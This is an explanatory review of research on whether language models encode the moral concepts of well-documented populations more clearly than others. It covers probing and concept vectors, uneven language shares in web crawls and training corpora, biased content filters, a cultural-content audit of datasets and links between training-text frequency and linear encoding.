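# Whose Moral Concepts Language Models Represent Most Clearly

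## What it means for a model to represent a moral concept clearly

Large language models learn to produce text from very large collections of existing text, which cover some populations far better than others. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) notes that training data is much more likely to include Christmas than Diwali, and New York than Nairobi. Researchers therefore ask whether models encode the moral concepts of well-documented populations more clearly than those of populations with little text. The answer matters for pluralistic alignment, the aim of building AI systems that serve people with differing values. The answer depends heavily on what "clearly" means, because different studies use the word for quite different measurements.

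### From text to hidden states

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers train a model on billions or trillions of examples to produce a base model. A language model learns at this stage to predict the next piece of text. In post-training, developers refine the base model using selected examples, human judgments of its answers, and tasks whose solutions they can check, such as mathematics problems. The model gets most of its information about the world from pretraining, while post-training shapes how it answers.

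Before a model processes a sentence, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Common words usually have their own token, and rare words are split into several. *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) examined how country names are split for BERT, an early language model. "Uzbekistan" was a single token, "Grenada" was split into three and "Eswatini" into four or more. The frequency of a name in the training text explained 38% of the variation in the number of pieces.

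The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, often a few thousand long, called the hidden state. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers in advance, so researchers have to work out afterwards what information they carry.

### A probe for fairness

The usual tool for that job is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states. Take an invented example. A researcher writes 200 short sentences about sharing. Half describe fair acts ("she split the prize money evenly with her partner") and half unfair ones ("she told her partner there was no prize and kept it"). She runs them through a model and saves one hidden state *h* per sentence at a chosen layer. On 150 of the sentences she fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score

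*w · h + b*

comes out positive for fair acts and negative for unfair ones. The model itself does not change. If the probe then sorts 47 of the remaining 50 sentences correctly, the difference between fair and unfair is readable from that layer. About 25 correct would be chance.

The same sentences yield a concept vector, a direction in the space of hidden states that separates examples of a concept from counterexamples. The simplest method is to subtract the average hidden state of the unfair sentences from the average hidden state of the fair ones. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) instead takes the probe's weights *w* and scales them to length one.

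What such a vector captures depends on the contrast used to build it, and published contrasts often differ from the one in the example. Reblitz-Richardson's fairness probe separates sentences about fairness or cheating from matched neutral sentences. Yu and colleagues contrast fairness scenarios with scenarios about loyalty, authority and other moral concerns, or with breaches of mere convention. Both contrasts test whether a model detects that a text is about fairness, not whether it distinguishes fair acts from unfair ones, which is closer to what most people mean by having the concept.

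Small test sets also make a probe's accuracy uncertain. Reblitz-Richardson had 40 sentence pairs for each moral concern and held back eight pairs, or 16 sentences, for testing. Every probe reached 100% accuracy at some layer, but a perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%. A study that compared two languages with tests of this size could not conclude much from a difference of one or two sentences.

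A probe can also score well just by memorizing words, such as "evenly" or "equal" if most of the fair sentences happen to contain them. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains a check devised by Hewitt and Liang. Researchers train a second probe on the same inputs with randomly assigned labels, so it can succeed only by memorizing, and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) still use this correction in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. It suits properties of single words, but Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to extend it to whole sentences, which moral probes mostly work on.

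### Four senses of "clearly"

One sense of clarity is **readability**: a concept is readable if a probe can recover it from the model's hidden states. Most studies of model internals measure readability because it is the easiest to measure.

In one sense, a model represents a concept clearly if the concept affects what the model writes. Probes can sometimes read a concept from a model even when it has little such effect. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read three variables from a model that processes nested brackets. Deleting two of them from the hidden states barely changed performance, while blocking the model's access to the third ruined it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for ordinary category relations in a larger model, Qwen3 14B. Probe accuracy was often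 reasonable, but the corresponding directions had only weak control over the model's word predictions.

Researchers test whether a model uses its representation of a concept by altering that representation and observing the model's answers. Yu and colleagues added a multiple of a concept vector to the hidden state while the model answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concern, the answers moved roughly in proportion to the amount added. This is good evidence that the vectors can change moral answers, but weaker evidence that the model relies on them when nobody intervenes, because the experiment added the vectors rather than removing them.

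A concept's representation can be clear in the sense of being varied. A word that occurs in many settings can have a wide spread of hidden states, one for each shade of use. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) measured that spread in BERT and found that it grew with a word's frequency in the training text (a correlation of 0.63). But frequent words were also harder for a probe to identify, with an error rate of 40% for words with more than 10 million occurrences, against 3% for words with between 100 and 1,000. So a frequent concept could have a more varied representation that is also harder to read. The study covered words in general and country names in an older model, so its numbers may not apply to moral concepts, but variety and readability still need to be measured separately.

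A model is **accurate** if its moral judgments match what members of a population say when asked. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) compared models with survey answers about acts such as divorce and tax cheating, on a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable). The average human answer was −0.58. All five models scored above zero, and their scores varied much less than the survey answers did. The models were tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about today's systems. Even high accuracy would not show that a model represents a moral concept clearly internally, because it could have memorized published survey results.

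### Three objects of study

Studies also differ in what they measure. Some measure how clearly a model represents a moral concept expressed in a given language, for example by testing whether hidden states separate fair acts from unfair ones as well for Bengali sentences as for English ones. A language is at best a rough stand-in for a population. Nigeria has the fourth-largest number of English speakers in the world, as Zhou and colleagues note, so "the English concept of fairness" is not one population's concept.

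Researchers also measure a model's default values, the values it expresses when the prompt names no culture. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) asked models multiple-choice survey questions without naming a country, then checked which countries' respondents the models' answers resembled.

The remaining object is the population estimate, a model's answer when asked how people in a named country or group would respond. Mohammadi and colleagues used sentences of the form "People in {country} believe {topic} is {moral judgment}" and compared the probabilities the model assigned to opposite endings, such as "always justifiable" and "never justifiable".

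These don't always go together. A model might predict Ethiopian survey answers well but give American-sounding answers by default and have muddled hidden states for Amharic sentences. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), which is about diversity in model output, likewise separates cultural knowledge from the values that models encode. The distinction also matters for changing a model's cultural alignment. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) lists three ways to do this: pretrain the model for a specific culture, change the language of the prompt, or name a culture in the prompt. Naming a culture draws on the model's estimates of that population's views but doesn't change its default values.

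### The human yardsticks

Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, which supply most of the participants in psychological research although most people live elsewhere. Research on language models repeatedly uses two instruments for measuring values, and both have a history in WEIRD societies.

Moral Foundations Theory divides moral concerns into a few categories, originally care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity). Its founders drew on evolutionary psychology and on anthropology, including fieldwork in India. The first questionnaire worked poorly across cultures. Atari, Haidt and colleagues concede in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* that its early East–West comparison relied on people who answered in English on a Western academic website, and that a later test of a short version in 27 countries found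 response patterns too different to compare scores meaningfully. Researchers disagree on how serious this problem is, since *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory* reports a stable five-part structure across 30 WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies. Atari and colleagues built a new questionnaire with data from 25 populations, in local languages, but PsyPost (2024) quotes their caveat that respondents had to be "educated enough to complete the surveys online".

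The new version of the theory splits fairness into equality (equal shares) and proportionality (shares that match effort or merit). The invented probe above labels an even split as fair, so a model could represent proportionality clearly and still do badly on it. The choice of categories can also hide cultural differences. Atari and colleagues cite a finding from India that Brahmins considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. The theory can classify this as a purity concern, but purity sentences written by Americans would be unlikely to include anything like it.

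The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries about their values and beliefs, in repeated waves. In the seventh wave, respondents rated 19 moral items, including euthanasia, political violence and tax cheating, on a scale from never to always justifiable. The survey began in 1981 "with substantial leadership from the United States", according to the Institute for Social Research's *U.S. participation in the 8th wave of the World Values Survey*, and has since covered 90 countries. This wide coverage partly answers the objection about Western origins, but it doesn't change who first chose the questions. The country averages that most studies use also hide disagreement within each country.

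### The hypothesis as a chain

The idea that well-documented populations get clearer moral concepts is a sequence of four claims, each of which could be false even if the others are true. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* comes close to stating the whole idea when it suggests that concepts frequent in Swahili or Bengali "might be less distinct in vector space", though this is an expectation rather than a measurement.

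- **Unequal text.** Training text contains much more material from some populations than from others. A balanced corpus would refute this. So, in a weaker way, would evidence that the extra text contains little about morality, since a million product listings teach a model nothing about fairness.
- **Learning that depends on frequency.** Models encode a concept better the more often they meet it. For facts such as capital cities there is direct support, as Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found. The claim would fail for moral concepts if rare ones reached the same quality as common ones, for instance because a model applies a fairness direction learned from English to Bengali sentences as well.
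- **Uneven representation.** Moral concepts of less-documented populations are less clear in hidden states. Equal results from probes in many languages would count against this, provided that the test sentences were equally good and native speakers had written them. Translated American sentences would only show that American concepts survive translation.
- **Uneven behavior.** The internal difference shows up in moral judgments and in population estimates, such as those that Zewail and colleagues compared with survey answers in 48 countries. The claim would fail if judgments were equally good despite unequal hidden states, or if correcting the hidden states left the judgments as they were.

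Uneven behavior alone is weak evidence about the earlier links, because it has at least two other possible causes. One is post-training. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models favor the opinions of WEIRD populations, especially after fine-tuning on human feedback. If this tilt came entirely from post-training, base models would not show it, so one test is to compare each base model with its post-trained version. Yu and colleagues made this comparison for moral foundations. All seven of their base models already separated the five foundations. Post-training had mixed effects, making care more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B but all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B. So the models have moral structure before post-training, at least for the English text they used. Yu and colleagues did not compare populations, so their results don't show where a WEIRD tilt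 comes from.

The other cause is weak language skill. A model that reads Amharic poorly will do poorly on moral questions in Amharic, whatever it encodes about Ethiopian morality. To check for this, researchers can ask about the same population in English and give the model non-moral tasks of similar difficulty in Amharic. If the gap between Amharic and English is as wide for weather reports as for fairness, it is not specific to moral concepts. Scarce text could still cause the gap, since models tend to perform worse in languages with little training data. But *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), which tested cultural facts rather than moral concepts, found that the makeup of the pretraining data explained only part of the difference between Western and non-Western languages.

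## Which populations the training text comes from

Of the four claims in the chain, the easiest to check is that some populations supply more training text than others, at least if language is used as a proxy for population. Text goes through several rounds of selection between the open web and a finished model, and researchers have measured most of these rounds. They have mainly counted languages, place names and spellings, none of which measures moral content.

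### Who writes online and what crawlers collect

Estimates of the English share of the web run from a fifth to a half, depending on whether they count pages or websites. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* puts English at 20% of all web pages, just ahead of Chinese at 19%. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026. For language models, the English share of the text that crawlers collect is more useful than either figure.

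Common Crawl is a nonprofit whose programs follow links across the web and save the pages they find. Many open training corpora start from its archives. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists each language's share of one of Common Crawl's 2026 crawls, along with its rough number of speakers. The last column below divides the share by the number of speakers, scaled so that English is 1.

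| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Pages per speaker (English = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500 | 41.06 | 1 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 1.6 |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72 | 1.7 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99 | 0.17 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66 | 0.30 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 | 0.02 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 | 3.8 |
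| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The number of speakers explains little of this. Icelandic and Fijian have about the same number of speakers, but Icelandic has 380 times as many pages. The shares seem fairly stable, since *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) gives 40.58% for English and 0.65% for Arabic in July 2026.

If OBDILCI's partly estimated figures are right, English has twice the share of Common Crawl's data that it has of the web, and Chinese has about a quarter of its web share. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content" and now asks volunteers for the addresses of sites in other languages. Thom Vaughan, a Common Crawl engineer, counts 67 contributors and over 4,700 addresses so far. That is a small number compared with the more than two billion pages in a single crawl, although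 each new address can lead the crawler to many others.

The training corpus of BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, was already this uneven. It was 30.04% English, 0.015% Swahili and 0.00007% Chichewa, a language with millions of speakers in and around Malawi. It had about 430,000 times as much English as Chichewa, close to the ratio of English to Fijian in the table.

Developers then choose how much of each language to use, and their choices have often favored English further. *Do You Know About My Nation?* reports that Llama 2's training text was 89.7% English and that only 8% of Llama 3's training data was multilingual. Both models are old, and OpenAI did not publish the mix even for GPT-4, so the best recent evidence comes from open corpora. One of these, FineWeb-2, contains only non-English web text. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open model trained partly on FineWeb-2,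 reports that the corpus is 13.3% Russian, 12.7% Mandarin, 9.4% German and 1.3% Arabic. Without English, the Common Crawl table would give German about 10% and Arabic about 1.1%, so cleaning the text seems to have left the gap between those two languages roughly unchanged.

The Apertus developers narrowed the gaps between languages by keeping only the top-rated 10% or 33% of documents in 20 well-supplied languages. Ready-made datasets seem to widen these gaps. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) examined Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets. Spanish speakers make up 6.8% of the world's population and Spanish pages make up 4.4% of a web crawl, but Spanish datasets make up only 0.2% of the volume on the site. The drop is smaller than it looks, because another 35% of the volume is in multilingual datasets, some of which will include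 Spanish.

Language shares also don't show who wrote the text. In a language with few pages, a few institutions can supply much of it. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb-2 for news outlets that governments own, operate or heavily influence. These outlets supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 7.8% of the Belarusian and 6.5% of the Amharic, compared with 0.2% of the Chinese. Some of them are editorially independent. Li and colleagues class 59% of the Uyghur state-media pages as coming from outlets under state control, but only 3% of the Hausa ones. A model learning how Uyghur writers use a word like "loyalty" will therefore learn it partly from state media.

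Publishers can also withdraw their pages from crawls. In English crawls, controlled outlets produced 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump in that share to independent outlets that began blocking crawlers. All state media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so the effect on English text as a whole is small.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for the errors of AI detectors. The share is higher in English than in other languages, and higher on the least-linked sites, such as those of small businesses and local organizations (27.5%), than on the most central ones (11.6%). As this text enters new training corpora, they come to reflect the habits of existing models as well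 as those of the populations whose languages the models write in.

### What language labels and filters remove

Corpus builders usually sort crawled pages by language first. The program Common Crawl uses recognizes 160 languages, so a page in any other language gets a wrong label or none. Burkert and colleagues warn that the program probably also undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. Some of the smallest reported language shares are therefore too low, and mislabeled text may never reach the corpus for its language.

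Filters then remove pages that look toxic, sexual or low-quality. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters for harmful text on English sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual words matched 99.3% of those that mentioned Central Americans, 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. But the filter built for Dolma, an open corpus, flagged only 8.1% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, so how much text is removed depends heavily on which filter a developer picks.

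These percentages leave out the sentences that every filter passed, so they do not show how much of all text about Central Americans a corpus loses. Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That share may be lower for filtered text in general, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

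Filters also remove text by or about other groups. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), every filter for harmful content removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that open corpora often underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language, a variety of English. It cites earlier work showing that the word list used to filter C4, an older web corpus, disproportionately removed text in this variety.

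None of these studies measured moral content. But moral surveys include many questions about sex and the family, and a filter for sexual words will probably remove some of the text where people argue about these subjects.

### Language, country and culture

The language table does not show which populations the pages come from, and most pages have no reliable country label. In a 2025 crawl, Common Crawl found that 42% of pages had country domains such as .br and 55% had generic ones such as .com. A .com page in English could come from Lagos, Delhi or Chicago.

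In some countries, people often write online in a second language. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but accounts for only 0.010% of crawled pages. Burkert and colleagues point out that the Philippine internet is largely in English. A count of Tagalog pages therefore understates how much Filipinos write, though it may fairly measure how much Tagalog moral vocabulary a model is trained on.

American usage dominates English training text. Nayeem and Rafiei (*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, 2026) collected 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as words ending in *-ize* and *-ise*. Across six pretraining corpora, the American share of matches ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a corpus of books. In 21 post-training datasets, American forms made up 76% of nearly 29 million matches. British conventions are also standard in much of India, Nigeria and Australia, so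 the imbalance probably affects more than Britain. But spelling is weak evidence of nationality, since an Indian programmer may well write "color", and it is weaker evidence of values.

Countries are not cultures, although researchers often treat them as such. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) lists its "110 cultures" as countries and regions, and puts South Africa in the same "English Speaking" group as the United States. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) objects to collecting data by fixed categories such as race, religion or nationality, because people enact culture in daily life and relationships. The Brahmin moral rule against a son cutting his hair after his father's death, for example, belongs to a particular community, so a corpus could hold plenty of text in Hindi, and plenty about India, without containing it.

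### The Culture Funnel audit

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026), from Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, is the largest attempt to measure cultural content directly. It covers more than 5.6 million samples from ten datasets. A language model, Command A, tagged each sample with its subject, task, location and kind of cultural content, if any, and a separate program identified the language.

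"Cultural" included foods, holidays and customs, social norms, stereotypes, and moral or political attitudes. Under the instructions, a request to translate a passage from Russian to Korean counted as cultural, but a request for information about Mount Everest did not.

| Dataset | Use | Samples tagged | Cultural (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 64.99 |
| Dolci Instruct | Post-training on instructions | 1.51 million | 12.06 |
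| UltraFeedback | Post-training on preferences | 61,900 | 17.89 |
| OpenThoughts | Post-training on reasoning | 110,000 | 0.76 |
| Aya | Post-training on instructions, written by a multilingual community | 134,000 | 67.99 |
| PRISM | Post-training on preferences, crowdsourced | 8,010 | 50.30 |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with AI | 2.91 million | 23.92 |

The cultural share of the text falls from pretraining to standard post-training data, which is the "funnel" of the title. Subject matter explains part of the fall, since mathematics rarely has cultural content and makes up 42% of the Dolci sample and 89% of OpenThoughts. But the share also falls within subjects. In the humanities and arts it drops from 88% in CulturaX to 49% in Dolci and 36% in UltraFeedback, and in finance it drops from 51% to 7% and 6% in the same datasets. People from many places wrote the prompts for Aya and PRISM,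 and these post-training datasets do have high cultural shares.

Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline from stage to stage, but their totals don't quite fit this, since UltraFeedback has a higher cultural share than Dolci. The comparison with pretraining is also uneven, because the model's input was whole documents for CulturaX but only prompts for the post-training data. A long web page is more likely to mention something cultural than a one-line question is, so some of the decline may reflect the length of the samples.

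To check the tags on a small scale, three native speakers each labeled 100 Aya prompts in English, Hindi, Arabic, French, Korean and two written forms of Chinese. Sahu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On cultural tags, the annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.24 to 0.57. The model's agreement with their majority ranged from 0.11 for traditional Chinese to 0.61 for Hindi, and was 0.27 for English. Agreement on whether a prompt implied a location was much better, at 0.90 or above in five of the seven sets. Nobody checked the tags on web pages. Tagging errors could easily account for the difference between 12% and 18%, but are unlikely to account for a fall from 65% to under 1%.

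Sahu and colleagues added the languages in each dataset one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. The share of cultural content in the data leveled off, but the number of countries and regions mentioned kept growing.

India was the most frequent location in the culturally tagged data from both CulturaX and Dolci, which complicates the common claim that models learn from "Western text". Sampling explains part of the CulturaX result. Sahu and colleagues took 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from every other language, which favors countries with many written languages. In the English documents alone, the United States came first with 18% of the cultural samples that had a location, and India came second with 8%. But India also led in Dolci, which they sampled uniformly except for leaving out code and tool use.

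Other regions are scarce in the data, as expected. Only one African and one South American location are in the top 50 in CulturaX. Representation is also uneven within languages. Spain accounts for 32% of located cultural samples in Spanish and Mexico for 13%, although Mexico has more than twice as many people.

The audit measures what models could learn from their training data, but not how much of it they retain. Sahu and colleagues say they don't know how much cultural knowledge post-training overwrites, though attaching cultural tags to the training data improved scores on some cultural tests.

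### Text about a population and text by it

The location tag records where the content is set, not where the author lives, so India's first place means that many samples are about India. A British travel guide to Indian weddings and an Indian bride's complaint about her in-laws would both be tagged as India.

Whether text is written by a population or about it matters more for morality than for facts. A foreign guidebook can report the date of a festival as well as a local newspaper can, but it is less likely to contain the arguments, excuses and reproaches through which people show what they think is wrong. A model trained mostly on outsiders' descriptions might give decent estimates of what a population believes, because such texts state what "people there" believe. It would have less opportunity to learn how members of the population apply their own moral concepts. This is a plausible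 inference that none of the audits tests.

Brazil may supply most of the Portuguese training text but only a small share of training data overall. It accounts for 74% of located cultural samples in the Portuguese part of CulturaX. Yet *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues in which data from South America averaged less than 0.2% of the text, speech and video datasets examined. The two studies used different material, so the figures are not directly comparable.

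No published study appears to count moral or normative text by population. The closest measure is a tag in the Culture Funnel audit for "shared moral, social, or political attitudes, beliefs, or values". The tag mixes moral views with political ones, and Sahu and colleagues do not report its totals by country. They do report that cultural knowledge and general references, such as foods and holidays, make up the largest part of the cultural content in every dataset. Other researchers could combine the released attitude and location tags to get a rough first count, but it would measure text about populations rather than text written by them. Tracing a model's moral answers back to training documents does not give totals by population either.

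The evidence that training text is unevenly distributed is strong for languages, reasonable for places, and indirect for moral content. Moral text in a language might be as scarce as other text in that language, or scarcer if the few available pages are mostly official news. It might also be less scarce, since religious texts are among the first things people translate into small languages.

### Whether evaluation datasets share the skew

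If the tests used to evaluate models share the training text's skew, good scores could hide weak coverage of other populations. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) searched 11 widely used text benchmarks for spellings, date formats, times and units of measurement. American conventions made up 62% to 94% of the matches. Excluding spelling, they were still the majority in eight of the 11 benchmarks. The evidence from some tests is limited, since only 6% of the questions in WinoGrande, a test of common sense, contained any of these conventions.

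Nayeem and Rafiei examined country mentions in the captions of five large image collections. The average correlation between a country's share of mentions and its share of world economic output was 0.78. This is compatible with a skew toward richer countries, but total output depends on population as well as income per person. The evidence also comes from captions, and none of the 11 text benchmarks is a survey of moral values.

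The choice of spelling, date or time conventions can change a test score. The official scoring program for DROP, a reading test, checks for exact matches. When Nayeem and Rafiei changed only the spelling, date format or time format of correct answers, the exact-match score fell from 100% to 33%.

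## How frequency in the training text shapes internal representations

Imbalances in the training text affect how well models represent moral concepts only if models encode a concept better when it appears more often. The most direct evidence that they do comes from facts about named things, such as capital cities and musicians' instruments. Merullo and colleagues compared how often such facts occurred in the training text of three open models with how simply the models encoded them. There is less evidence on culture, and it covers country names, foods, clothing and place names, not moral concepts.

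### Approximating a fact with a linear map

When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", many layers of computation turn the hidden state of the name into a prediction of "trumpet". For some relations, a single simple formula gives nearly the same result for almost every subject. Merullo and colleagues looked for such formulas with a method that Hernandez and colleagues had published in 2024. Let *s* be the hidden state of the subject at a middle layer, *c* the prompt, which includes a few solved examples, and *F(s, c)* the final hidden state, from which the model picks its next word. The approximation is

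*F(s, c) ≈ Ws + b*

Here *W* is a table of numbers and *b* is a list of numbers. The same *W* and *b* have to work for every musician.

Researchers find *W* from eight examples of the relation. For each example, they calculate how much each number in the final hidden state would change if they nudged each number in *s*, and then they average the eight tables. The constant *b* is the average, over the same examples, of the part of the output that the tables don't account for.

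The formula can be scored on faithfulness, the share of subjects for which it picks the same word as the model. Causality is a stricter score. Researchers run *W* backwards to work out how to change the hidden state of "Miles Davis" to get "guitar", then make that change inside the model and check whether it now predicts "guitar". Merullo and colleagues prefer causality because a barely trained model that predicts the same word for everything can score well on faithfulness. Causality also tests whether the representation affects what the model writes, which readability alone does not show.

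They applied the method to 25 factual relations, such as a country's capital or a person's mother. They later dropped one, the continent of a landmark, because 74% of the answers were Antarctica.

Merullo and colleagues needed models with public training text so they could count how often a subject and its object, such as "Miles Davis" and "trumpet", appeared together. OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, comes with both the text and the order in which it was used in training. They searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names and terms. They counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, the fixed-length stretch of text that a model processes at once. Because they had the order of the text, they could work out how often each pair had appeared by each of eight points in OLMo's training. For GPT-J, an older model,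 they had to count within whole documents instead.

### Frequency thresholds

The correlation between a relation's causality score and the average co-occurrence count of its subject and object was 0.82. It was 0.66 for subject frequency alone and 0.59 for object frequency alone, so a model seems to need training text in which the two appear together.

Merullo and colleagues treat a relation as nearly perfectly linear when its causality score is above 0.9. On average, relations reached that level once their pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. When this happened in training made little difference, and relations that passed the threshold early usually had a good linear map already. The smallest model needed the most exposure, which suggests that larger models learn from fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish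 this. All three are small by current standards, so the thresholds for today's leading models may be much lower.

A model can also recall a fact correctly without encoding it linearly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given five solved examples, but the causality score for that relation was only 44%. Stars and their constellations appeared together in the training text about 21 times on average. A test that only scores the model's answers would therefore miss differences in how linearly it encodes facts.

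Merullo and colleagues also tried to predict how often terms occur in the training text from the quality of the linear maps. Their predictor, built on OLMo, estimated how often an object occurred in GPT-J's training text to within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a predictor that used only the model's accuracy and confidence. This could help with models whose developers keep the training text secret, for instance to estimate how often names from a particular culture occur in it. Individual estimates are unreliable, though. The name "Princess Diana" occurred about 27,000 times, but the predictor gave 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. The predictor also did barely better than guessing the average at predicting co-occurrences.

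None of this proves that frequency causes linear encoding, because frequent facts might differ from rare ones in other ways, such as appearing in more standard wording. To show causation, researchers would have to retrain a model with some of the text added or removed, which Merullo and colleagues say was too expensive.

### What a threshold would mean for a small language

If a model trains on 2 trillion tokens and needs 1,000 co-occurrences to encode a pair well, a pair that can appear anywhere in the text has to occur once per 2 billion tokens on average. A pair that appears in only one language has to be more common within that language, and the smaller the language's share of the text, the more common the pair has to be. The table uses the shares from BLOOM's training corpus.

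| Language | Share of text (%) | Tokens in the language | One co-occurrence needed per |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.04 | 601 billion | 600 million tokens |
| Swahili | 0.015 | 300 million | 300,000 tokens |
| Chichewa | 0.00007 | 1.4 million | 1,400 tokens |

Three hundred thousand tokens is the length of two or three novels. Many pairs of Swahili words would appear together at least once in that much text, such as "Tanzania" and "Dar es Salaam", but the name of a local custom and the word people use to condemn it might not. A Chichewa pair would have to appear together every few pages, and very few do.

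A threshold would also make the effect of scarce text very uneven across languages. A language with 5% of the text would need one co-occurrence per 100 million tokens, a rate that is easy to reach. So English might have little advantage over German for most concepts, despite having several times as much text. Both would have a large advantage over Chichewa.

The example assumes that a threshold from mostly English text applies to other languages, which is doubtful. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They measured whether the model recalled a fact, not whether it encoded the fact linearly. Frequency was again a strong predictor, with a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of a correct answer. But the cutoff that best separated recalled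 facts from the rest was 108 co-occurrences for English, 3,485 for Arabic and 12 for Spanish. These numbers are rough, since the Spanish cutoff classified only 60% of facts correctly, but they are not evidence of a single threshold for all languages.

The model also recalled some facts that rarely appeared in its training text in the language of the question. In Arabic, it correctly answered questions about 209 facts that fell below the frequency cutoff. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, where the same facts were common. For these questions, the hidden states were closer to those of the English translations than they were for rare facts that the model got wrong. Transfer was mostly limited to relations whose answers are names from a short list, such as continents and religions, though it helped more widely in languages that share the Latin alphabet with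 English.

The table therefore describes a worst case, in which a pair has no counterpart in a larger language. "Malawi" and "Lilongwe" appear together in plenty of English text, so a model can learn how they are related without Chichewa text. But if people draw a moral distinction only in Chichewa, the model has to learn it from Chichewa text.

### Later tests of the link

Two later studies support a link between frequency and what models learn, but suggest that it is looser than a correlation of 0.82 implies.

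*LMEnt* (2025) describes a set of small models trained on Wikipedia, with a record of every passage that mentions each person, place or thing. The record includes indirect mentions such as "his hometown", which a search for names would miss. The number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer was a better predictor of correct answers than how often either appeared alone or their Wikipedia page views. But between one checkpoint and the next, the largest model learned 8% of the facts that had appeared ten times or fewer in its training text, and forgot 5.2% of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times.

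Wording may explain part of this. Among very frequent facts, the model did better on those whose passages explicitly named both the subject and the answer. If the same is true of morality, models would tend to do worse on concepts that people mostly leave implicit. People seldom write down a rule that everyone around them already follows, so the training text might contain many examples of people following a norm but few statements of it.

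When a prompt stated something false, such as "The capital of France is Rome", the model was also more likely to answer in line with it if the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, also studied linear maps, using a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, and 28 relations. The rank correlation between co-occurrence and the quality of the map was only 0.46, while the frequency of the object alone correlated more strongly, at 0.57. They scored faithfulness instead of causality and counted co-occurrences anywhere in a document, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier one. It does show that the strength of the link depends on how researchers measure it.

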